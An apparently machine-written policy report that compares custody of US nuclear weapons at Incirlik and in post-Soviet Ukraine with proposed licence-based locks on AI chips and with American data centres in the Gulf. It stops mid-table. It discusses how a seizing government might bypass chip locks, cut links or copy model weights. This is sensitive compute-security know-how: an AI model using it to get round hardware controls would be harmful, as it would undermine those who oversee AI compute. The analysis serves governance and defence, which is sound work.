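The year before, Henry Owen, a planner at the State Department, had opposed stationing Jupiter missiles in Turkey because they "could not easily be recalled if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power". He feared that such a government might start a nuclear war by firing them in haste or by mistake.

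The officers who took power in Turkey in 1960 do not seem to have threatened the American weapons. Although American officials had warned about the danger, the Kennedy administration went ahead with sending new Jupiter nuclear missiles to Turkey in 1961, partly because Turkey insisted on having them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, promised his colleagues the best feasible controls.

In 1966 the American embassy suspected that Turkey might want its own bomb. A source it considered reliable said that General Refik Tulga, who had taken part in the coup, and a physics professor had asked Turkey's mineral research agency to help develop one. The project apparently went nowhere. But if the report was true, a former coup leader who wanted nuclear weapons planned to have them built in Turkey rather than take American ones.

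In September 1980 the Turkish high command seized power through the regular chain of command. The American nuclear weapons remained in Turkey afterwards. The National Security Archive's documents on the weapons' security end in 1975, so they do not cover what precautions American commanders took during the coup. A coup of this kind should be less dangerous to a foreign garrison than the 2016 attempt, because the same generals control the Turkish bases before and after it.

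### Would a host try to take them?

None of these governments is known to have seized a nuclear weapon by force, not even a Greek junta that was willing to take American munitions or a Turkish government that was angry enough to close American bases. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited 81 and 104 intercontinental missiles, gave them up with much less bargaining than Ukraine.

The record is reassuring, but it covers only a few governments, and each had strong reasons to avoid a fight. In 1974 the United States supplied 90 per cent of the Turkish military's equipment. Ukraine badly needed Western money and recognition. No host in this group had decided that it could do without the owner and the governments that supported the owner.

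Ukraine also gained physical control without a raid, because the people guarding the weapons changed their allegiance. That could not easily happen at Incirlik, where the guards are American. If Turkish troops had guarded the bombs and the United States had held only the codes, the coup attempt would have been much more dangerous.

### Would the locks outlast a host?

No host is known to have seriously tried to bypass the locks, so the estimate for Ukraine is the best evidence available. It applies poorly to Turkey, which has much less nuclear expertise than Ukraine inherited. But getting one bomb to work is a smaller task than taking command of a missile force.

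The estimate shows how long a lock might need to last. If Ukraine had started work on the codes when it claimed administrative control in April 1992, it would have finished between April and October 1993, before the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in January 1994. The locks gave the negotiators useful time, but the negotiations succeeded because Kyiv had decided the weapons were not worth keeping.

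Schlosser and Rofer disagree about whether bypassing the locks would take hours or months, but the difference matters less when the possible thief is a government, because a host that controls the ground can hide a stolen bomb and wait. The owner then has to either persuade or force the host to return it, and even a very good lock only delays that choice.

### Can the owner leave without consent?

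Moscow could not recover the strategic warheads until Kyiv agreed. It had the codes, claimed the warheads as its own, and could threaten Ukraine's gas supply, but it still had to compensate Ukraine with fuel and cancelled debt. It also had help from the United States, which wanted the same outcome and provided some of the money. If Turkey refused to release the bombs at Incirlik, Washington would have no stronger outside power to help it.

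American leaders reached a similar conclusion in 1975. Schlesinger told Ford that "we can't get [redacted] without their agreement". He probably meant the weapons and the Turks, though "their" may refer to Congress. Brown added that the United States had joint instructions with Turkey for "destruction", so the two countries had apparently agreed on how to destroy the weapons in an emergency.

The tactical weapons in Ukraine are a partial exception. Ukraine had consented to their removal, but Russia withdrew them so quickly that the Ukrainian president apparently lost track. Russia could do this because it acted in the first months after independence, before Ukraine had worked out what it wanted in return. That supports Kristensen's view that weapons should be withdrawn before a crisis makes them valuable to the host. By the time Russia wanted the strategic warheads, Ukraine had learned to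 agree on terms first, and it demanded compensation for the tactical weapons as well.

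## How a locked bomb differs from a locked data centre

A country that cannot fly its weapons home without the host's consent has to rely on the locks inside them. Some researchers have proposed comparable locks for the specialised chips that train and run AI models. With these locks, somebody in one country could stop a data centre in another from working by withholding permission.

A locked data centre would be foreign-keyed compute, which is located in a host state but runs only while a foreign government, company or group of key-holders permits it. A cloud service that an American company runs in Europe already loosely fits this definition. AI chips that no one can use without a foreign key are still only designs.

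### Which locks exist

Cloud access control is the only one of the proposed locks in everyday use. The company that operates a data centre can suspend a customer's account or stop giving them chips to run on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through its chips, rates this lock as ready to use now. This lock also reaches a lot of foreign compute. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of these projects, or 48 per cent by investment value.

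The US government has already used this kind of control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. According to Chavez's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. The government later reversed the order.

That order stopped a service but did not change the chips. Anyone who took over a data centre could try to wipe the operator's software and install their own, and nothing in today's chips seems designed to prevent this. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's chips, which dominate the AI market, do not and should not have kill switches.

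An expiring licence would put the lock inside the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design, in which thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. The block generates a random number and sends it to the key-holder, who signs it with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. Each licence is valid for only one random number, so nobody can use it twice. Petrie's examples range from two licences a day to one a month.

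Other versions would slow the chips down instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip without a licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A site with 100,000 unlicensed chips would then have about as much computing power as one with 1,000 licensed chips.

Licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of their chips (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggested that existing AI chips could support expiring licences within a year, through changes to the low-level software that controls them. NVIDIA's statement suggests that it has not taken up the idea.

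With a remote off signal, by contrast, the chips run until they receive a command to stop. Petrie rejects this approach because there is no reliable way to send the command to chips that are in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet.

Tamper response would protect the other locks from someone with tools. One design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the secrets inside and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the design as needing research and development.

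Multi-party approval would split the key among a chosen group of governments, so that a large training run could begin only after all of them, or a majority, had signed to approve it. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and rates the idea speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen if one of the governments does not respond.

Current American bills deal mostly with where chips are. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. But the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, is about smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government up to a year to require some mechanism for checking whether anyone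 has illegally diverted a chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the draft bill avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves the question of slowing chips down for later study.

Even the location checks are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the act was one of three chip bills that might go into the annual defence bill. On 3 December lawmakers were still trying to include chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that NVIDIA already requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software to prove where their chips are.

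Knowing where a chip is does not stop it from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, says a chip would keep working as designed even after someone had moved it. If a host seized a data centre, a check would only confirm that the chips were still at their known location.

### The layers compared

Most of the layers of control at Incirlik have a rough counterpart in a data centre.

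| Layer at Incirlik | Who held it in 2016 | Counterpart in a foreign-keyed data centre | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the PAL | United States | Key that signs licences or off signals | Key-holder abroad |
| Vault | United States | Sealed enclosure around each chip | Operator, until someone seizes the site |
| Guards and inner fence | United States | Technicians and private security staff | Operator, under the host's law |
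| Outer perimeter and gates | Turkey | The site and the roads to it | Host |
| Runway and airspace | Turkey | Data cables and satellite links | Mostly the host |
| Electricity | Turkey | Grid or on-site power plant | Host |
| Supply routes | Turkey | Spare parts, fuel and visiting engineers | Host |

At Incirlik the United States had the code, the vaults and armed people next to them, while the foreign owner of a seized data centre would have only the key. The sealed enclosure might still work, but the owner would have nobody there to check.

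Communications links also matter more to a data centre than the runway at Incirlik did to the bombs. The Americans needed the runway only to move or use the bombs, so the bombs themselves were unaffected when Turkey closed it. A data centre needs its links all the time. They carry the customers' work, the licences, any off signal and, if someone steals a model, possibly the stolen copy.

### What waiting costs

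A B61 nuclear bomb deters attack even while it is locked in a vault. Nobody had to operate the bombs at Incirlik in July 2016, and they were as powerful after the blackout as before it. A data centre, by contrast, is useful only while it is running. If its chips sit idle for a week, the owner permanently loses that week of computing.

Somebody who stole a B61 could hide it, spend a year on the lock and still have a nuclear bomb. Chips lose their value much faster, so a long delay reduces what a thief can gain. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. Ukraine would have needed 18 months, on the upper estimate, to take full control of its missiles. If a data centre stayed locked for that long and received no new chips, its share of the total would fall by about 70 per cent at the rate Petrie cites.

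A thief also needs many chips, because one AI chip is of little use for training an advanced model, whereas one B61 can destroy a city. Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If a laboratory took a week to unlock each chip, it would need almost 200 years to unlock 10,000 one after another. It could work on several at once, but in practice it would need a method that worked on all of them to get a useful data centre.

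Waiting also harms the data centre's owner. A host could cause that harm without breaking any lock, by keeping the power off. Turkey could not have done comparable damage to the bombs by cutting off Incirlik's electricity for six days.

### Electricity as a second key

The garrison at Incirlik could guard the bombs without Turkish electricity, but chips cannot compute without power. A host that supplies the electricity can therefore stop the chips by cutting it off, just as the key-holder can by withholding a licence. As long as the lock holds, neither can run the chips alone. For a time, launching the missiles in Ukraine similarly required orders from both Moscow and Kyiv.

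During the blackout, a C-5M flew 5,500 gallons of fuel to Incirlik. If a generator gets 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity from each gallon, roughly a third of the energy in diesel, the whole load yields 77 megawatt-hours. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts would use that up in about 46 minutes.

This is only an estimate, and a more efficient generator might make the fuel last nearly an hour. Running the same site for six days would take about a million gallons, so a C-5M with a similar load would have to land every 46 minutes, 187 times in all. Some sites will be much larger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that training the largest models might take 5 gigawatts by 2030. At a site of that size, the same planeload would last 55 seconds.

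An airlift therefore could not keep a large data centre running against the host's wishes. It could bring enough fuel to power the lights, the cameras and a few servers. An on-site power plant would help, but its gas or diesel would still have to cross the host's territory.

The host's veto could also help the owner. Cutting the power was a crude way to ground the plotters' aircraft in 2016, since aircraft can fly from a base that runs on generators. It would work much better against plotters in a large data centre. A government that had lost the building but still controlled the grid could stop the chips within minutes, or hours if the site had backup generators and full fuel tanks.

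If a third party attacks a data centre, neither the host nor the key-holder can keep the machines running. Iran, for example, targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026).

### Staff instead of a garrison

The American guards at Incirlik were authorised to kill intruders. A commercial data centre has technicians and private security staff who must obey local law, so they will let in police who have a court order.

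Richardson and colleagues explain that the host can claim authority over a data centre on its territory, and that another government can claim authority because the operator is one of its companies. Whether either claim leads to real control depends on the power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. During a seizure, the host's police would be inside the building, while the foreign government could only give orders to the company's headquarters.

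Companies are now making some sites more local because foreign customers fear an American cut-off. Chavez writes that European Union residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and that Amazon plans to have only EU citizens operate it in future. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners can use if it ever has to stop its service. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off but not prevent one. They would probably also make a seizure easier, since the people who know how to run the site would already be under local authority. Ukraine gained physical control of the warheads on its territory when their guards changed allegiance.

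### Models can be copied

A data centre may also hold the weights of a trained AI model, which are the numbers that training produces, and these may be more valuable than the chips. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips that have no lock. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner might not notice the theft, whereas a B61 has to be moved on a trailer and its owner would notice that it was gone.

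A lock on the chips does not stop a host from taking the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside the data centre and monitoring the site closely, but monitoring is hard once the host has thrown out the monitors. Encryption helps if the owner keeps the key, though Chavez points out that it works best on data that is stored or in transit, and does not by itself protect data that a computer is using. Newer chips can process data in a protected area, but this does not yet fully solve the problem, especially for large-scale training. A host that took over a running site would therefore have a better chance of getting the weights than one that found the machines switched off.

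Being able to copy the weights also helps their owner, who can erase every copy in the host country and lose nothing, provided there is another copy at home. The Americans at Incirlik could perhaps have disabled their bombs, but each one would then supposedly have needed a complete overhaul.

### One night, six days and thirty days

The events of July 2016 provide a rough test of an expiring licence and a remote off signal. Suppose there had been a data centre at Incirlik, and each licence allowed its chips 30 days of full use.

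The coup attempt lasted one night. If it had come at a random point between renewals, the chips would have had 15 days of allowance left on average, and the chance of the allowance running out during a 12-hour night would have been about one in 60. The licence would almost certainly not have stopped the plotters, who would have had half a day of computing by morning. But it would have limited them to 30 days' worth at most, even if they had kept the site. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the most capable systems took months to train. Thirty days would be too short to train one, but more than enough to use a model that was already there.

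An off signal could have done much better if it had arrived, because it might have stopped every chip within seconds. But the plotters could have blocked it by cutting the data links, so the owner would have had to learn of the seizure before they did. Late on the night of the coup attempt, officials in Washington were still saying that Incirlik was unaffected.

The six-day blackout would have stopped the chips whichever lock they had, but the locks differ in what happens when the power comes back. In Petrie's design, the allowance in each block starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the chips would stay locked until new licences arrived, even if the old ones had weeks left to run. Chips that could only receive an off signal would start up again and, if the host was still blocking communications, work for whoever controlled the building.

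| Situation | 30-day licence, Petrie's design | Remote off signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters hold the site for one night with the links open | Chips almost certainly keep running | Chips stop if the owner sends the signal |
| Plotters cut the links first and hold the site for one night | Chips almost certainly keep running | Chips keep running |
| Power fails for six days and returns with the links still cut | Chips stay locked | Chips start up and run |
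| Host keeps the site for months with power on and links cut | Chips stop after at most 30 days of full use | Chips keep running |
| Links to a friendly site fail for six days, with power on | About one chance in five that the chips stop | Chips keep running |

The reset at power-on would also give loyal staff something like the command disablement that American bombs usually have. Before leaving, a technician could lock the whole site by briefly cutting all power to the chips, including from the backup batteries. The reset would be a nuisance in peacetime, because every chip would need a new licence after an ordinary power failure.

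A shorter licence would stop a thief sooner. With one-day licences, plotters who cut the links would have lost the use of the chips within a day, and perhaps during the night. But a friendly site would also stop after a day without contact. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for renewals handled by people rather than over a direct digital connection.

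Couriers are more practical than they sound. Petrie estimates that the security blocks need to send out about 10 kilobytes of data. If that figure is for one chip, the requests from 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte and fit on an ordinary memory stick. Bottled water reached Incirlik during the blackout, so a courier might have got through too. But couriers work only while the people at the gates let them in.

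A licence that expires after a few days is clearly better than an off signal in a long seizure, because it works even when communications fail. Neither is dependable if the seizure lasts only one night. An owner could use both. The signal might stop the chips at once, and if it did not get through, the licence would still run out.

### Would the locks hold?

The case for expiring licences is that they would need no garrison or runway, and nobody would have to act during a crisis. The Americans at Incirlik had to defend a fence around 21 shelters. Someone who wanted to use chips of Petrie's design without a valid licence would have to defeat most of the thousands of blocks on each chip without damaging the neighbouring circuits, and repeat this on thousands of other chips. They could not steal the signing key from the chips, because each block contains only the public half of the key, which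 can check a licence but not make one.

Though more sceptical about these designs, Ansari agrees that a government with a specialised laboratory could cut into a chip and alter its circuits but could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one by one. This is an advantage over the lock on a bomb, because defeating even one of those would be a catastrophe.

Ansari also doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers had added protection against known attacks. This probably does not rule out the design. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Blocks ten times as large would use 5 per cent, which is a large share but possible, and a designer could use fewer of them.

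The first objection is that nobody has built such a lock. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Data centres already in foreign countries will not have these locks unless someone can fit them to existing chips.

A lock is also hardest to protect after a seizure. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of three kinds of opponent. The mildest spends little on attacks and fears discovery, the second spends a lot but still wants to stay hidden, and the worst spends heavily and does not care who knows. A government that had openly taken over a foreign data centre would be the worst kind. Ansari argues that locks for governing AI do not have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, much as international nuclear inspectors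 rely on seals and records. Belfield similarly wants inspectors to check data centres for altered chips. These checks make sense for a country that is pretending to obey an agreement, but evidence of tampering would be of little use against a host that had already thrown the owner out.

Ansari worries most about attacks that open every chip at once. A government might, for example, hide a weakness in the chips during manufacturing or find a flaw in their design. NVIDIA similarly argues that kill switches would be "single points of failure" and a gift to hackers. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way in. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it.

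Petrie's design partly answers this objection because it uses thousands of independent blocks instead of a single switch. But the signing key is still a weak point. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and if an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could ever unlock the chips again. Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted backups in widely separated places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key.

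Suppose five governments, including the host, share control of the key that licenses the chips. If all five must sign, the host cannot license the chips alone, but it can block the others. If three signatures are enough, the others can license them without the host, but the host could keep a seized site running with the help of two allies. Under either rule, the key would be harder to steal than a single key kept in one place.

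Expiring licences would probably work against plotters who held the building for a few weeks, or against a well-funded criminal group. Nobody can say with confidence that they would work against a capable government that had the chips, staff and electricity for a year. Peurifoy, the retired weapons engineer, thought that the lock on a bomb could only give someone time to recover it. Nobody would be coming to recover the chips, so their lock would have to hold until they were too old to be worth unlocking.

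## American AI data centres in the Gulf as a present-day test

American companies already run ordinary data centres in the Gulf, where other governments supply the power and much of the defence. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit some of these data centres. Nobody has built a data centre whose chips need a foreign licence to keep running, so these sites are the closest existing counterpart to Incirlik, though the layers of control are divided differently.

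### The 2025 agreements

When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, American technology companies announced many deals with Saudi, Emirati and Qatari partners. One was for a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometre) campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. Only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers could use the chips.

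The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. OpenAI will be its main user, and the American company Oracle is a partner. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site as under construction. It projected that the full gigawatt would be ready in the first quarter of 2028, with computing power equal to about two million NVIDIA H100 chips. An undated satellite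 view from Epoch AI shows two partly built buildings and no computing capacity in use. The first 200 megawatts may therefore be late.

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs largely to the state's investment fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centres and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026).

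The chips arrived slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 of NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell processors to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, but by July 2026 it had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

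Amazon's data centres are older and do more general work. Its cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened one group in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the UAE in 2022.

### Who owns, runs, guards and powers the sites

| | Incirlik's bombs, July 2016 | Amazon's Gulf data centres | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | United States | Amazon | Probably G42, for the chips |
| Operator | US Air Force | Amazon | G42 with American companies |
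| Guards on the ground | US forces inside the fence, Turkey outside | Presumably private staff, with the host's police outside | Not public |
| Airspace | Turkey | Host government | UAE |
| Electricity | Turkey, with American generators as backup | Host's grid, with backup on site | UAE, from planned nuclear, solar and gas power |

Amazon's sites resemble Incirlik more closely than Stargate UAE does, because an American company owns and runs them on another country's territory. Epoch AI thinks G42, an Emirati company, will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE. If so, the most valuable American property there may be OpenAI's models.

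Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, with mostly American investors. That would give Washington more authority over its managers. But the data centre, most of its staff and its power supply would still be in Abu Dhabi, so the change would give Washington much less control in a seizure than it does in law.

Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the campus is close to Al Dhafra, an air base outside Abu Dhabi that hosts US forces. Those troops have no publicly known role in guarding the chips. They are also guests on Emirati territory, as the Americans at Incirlik were in Turkey, and would have to either get the host's cooperation to drive to the campus or go without it.

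The electricity would have to come from the UAE. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the 5-gigawatt campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. No foreign owner could replace that supply. The planeload of fuel that helped Incirlik through its blackout would run just the Stargate UAE part of the campus for less than five minutes. In a shortage, the Emirati government would have to choose between powering foreign companies' chips and powering its residents' air conditioning.

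### The export rule of July 2026

Washington's main formal control over the Gulf sites is its power to decide who may buy the chips. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries that includes long-standing American allies. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the UAE's support in the Iran war as one reason, and adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

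Press reports described the chips as now licence-free, which is only partly right. The rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempts certain recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42
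- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

A shipment is exempt only if the company receiving it and everyone who will use the chips are on the list. Moving chips from a listed company to an unlisted one inside the UAE also requires a licence. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

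The law firm Squire Patton Boggs stresses that the rule widens exceptions for recipients approved by name and leaves the licensing system in place. Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. Both descriptions are accurate, because the licence requirement remains but the companies most likely to buy chips in large numbers are exempt from it.

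Just Security's article doesn't mention that the exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau announces otherwise. If the two companies have not become American by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach full size about a year later, so Washington will have a chance to reconsider while the site is probably still growing.

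The deadline resembles an expiring licence, but the rule covers only exports and transfers. If G42's approval lapsed, it would stop receiving new chips, while the installed ones would keep running. Stargate UAE might still receive some new chips, because OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no expiry date, and one of them could perhaps import and own the chips instead of G42.

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment, and its chip purchases still need American approval. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar terms.

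### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire", according to the company's first account on its status page. 404 Media reported that around 60 Amazon services were down in the region.

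The next day, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. Water from the fire suppression systems then did more damage.

Amazon divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this failed because the attack took out two of the UAE's three zones at the same time and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had spread their data across zones within a region were prepared for accidents but not for an enemy who could hit several buildings in a day.

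In April the fighting disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 30 April, Amazon said that neither region could support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that Amazon had stopped charging for both regions and that full recovery could take nearly half a year. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

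On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It continued work on the other two Emirati zones. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will last at least ten months unless service returns before then.

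Most customers had moved by then, either by restoring backups elsewhere or by copying whatever data they could still reach, according to an Amazon statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the site's location, which had not been public. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Stargate UAE would go ahead on its original site with some added protection, but the campus's other 4 gigawatts would probably go to several places around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains, as well as interceptors and jamming equipment to stop drones. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

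Dispersing data centres, like storing weapons in separate vaults at NATO's bases, reduces what one attack can destroy but gives defenders more places to protect. With data centres, they must also protect more power lines and cables, which cannot be sheltered inside a mountain.

### What the strikes tested

The strikes show that Amazon depended on its host countries for defence. It could install sprinklers and backup generators, but it could not shoot down drones. American forces in both countries did not prevent the damage. American ownership may have attracted the strikes, since Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military.

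Amazon also depended on its host countries for power and repairs. Its backup systems could not make up for damage to the equipment that delivered electricity inside the sites. Amazon said it was working closely with local authorities in Bahrain on the recovery, and a foreign company repairing buildings in a war zone has little choice but to work with them.

The work in the data centres was easier to remove than the bombs at Incirlik. Amazon's customers could move it over cables, without an aircraft or a convoy, as long as the links and some of the machines still worked. The chips stayed where they were, but anyone with a recent copy of their data abroad could start again on other chips.

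That advantage depends on a small number of cables. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written as the war was approaching, notes that four undersea cables were cut in the Red Sea in 2024, disrupting about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A similar break during an attack would slow an evacuation and could delay a licence renewal or block an off signal.

The strikes did not test custody, because nobody tried to take control of the data centres. There was no coup or police raid in Bahrain or the UAE. Published accounts describe no dispute between Amazon and either government, and Amazon and both governments wanted the machines working again.

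In March, customers lost their data because the machines holding it were damaged. In a seizure, the building would be intact and the power on, but the owner's staff would be outside or under someone else's orders. The main fear would be that somebody was using the chips and copying the models. The data loss in March doesn't show how well the same machines would protect data from a thief with access to the building.

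The sites were also general cloud data centres, and Amazon's customers each needed only a small part of another region. A cluster for training advanced models holds more valuable property in one place, and a company like OpenAI, which would have trouble finding a spare gigawatt, may have no other cluster of that size to move to.

### The argument over siting

CSIS makes a strong case for building AI data centres in the Gulf, but also warns about doing so. Data centres need more electricity than the American grid can easily provide, and the Gulf has cheap energy and fewer regulatory obstacles. Its governments want AI whether or not the United States supplies it. China's chips are less advanced, but CSIS argues that China restricts their export less tightly than the United States restricts its own, and that China leads in open models. If Gulf companies build on American technology instead,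 Washington gains influence over them and over the African and Asian markets they hope to serve.

This influence can be real. G42 got rid of Chinese technology under American pressure. In 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to keep its investment promises before it approved the November exports, and it attached strict security and reporting requirements. But all of this happened before G42 had the chips it wanted. A supplier has less to withhold once a site is full, though it keeps some influence because chips become outdated within a few years and a company that wants to keep up has to buy more.

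Just Security argues against the July rule on the grounds that the administration gave up control over compute and received little in return, since the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China. American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres were conditions of the export licences, so they end for companies that no longer need a licence. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees, saying that the change makes AI more secure and that some of the commentary was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

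The objection about remote access is the strongest of these, because it concerns a safeguard that existed and then lapsed. A customer in China could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi without anyone smuggling a chip, and an inspector would still find every chip where it should be.

Just Security also warns that the rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. Turkey's experience suggests some caution about that claim, since Washington made few visible concessions to Ankara because of the bombs. Stargate UAE itself could not have won the UAE its upgrade either, because the site was almost certainly not running yet. The UAE's support in the war and its investments better explain the upgrade, and Just Security adds the financial ties between Trump's family and G42's owner. But the bombs at Incirlik had little daily use. If American companies came to rely on chips in the UAE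 for their everyday work, the UAE could hurt them by slowing a repair or cutting the power, much as Turkey hurt American intelligence in 1975 by closing the listening stations.

The war has also weakened the commercial argument for the Gulf. In a cost model described by Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war, slightly less than in the United States. If the war adds six months, raises construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent, and requires insurance that costs 0.5 per cent of the investment each year, building in the UAE would probably earn less than building in the United States.

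Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, asking which kinds of computing can go in which countries and on what terms. Answering users' questions works better from a data centre near them, while training can happen almost anywhere. That suggests training the most advanced models in the United States and serving Gulf customers from the Gulf. This would limit how much training capacity a host could seize or an enemy could bomb. It would give less protection against theft, because a data centre has to hold a model's weights to answer questions with it.

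### Which conditions Incirlik met

Brookings's August 2026 paper opens a nine-month project, funded by Google's charitable arm, and lists what the United States should examine before it relies on a foreign site. It does not yet propose finished conditions. CSIS offers fewer specifics, but it cites the security and reporting requirements on the November 2025 exports and calls for sustained efforts to manage conflict in the region. These points can be turned into conditions and compared with the garrison at Incirlik.

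| Condition | Source | Incirlik, July 2016 | Stargate UAE, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps operational control | Brookings | Met inside the fence | Partly, as G42 shares in running the site |
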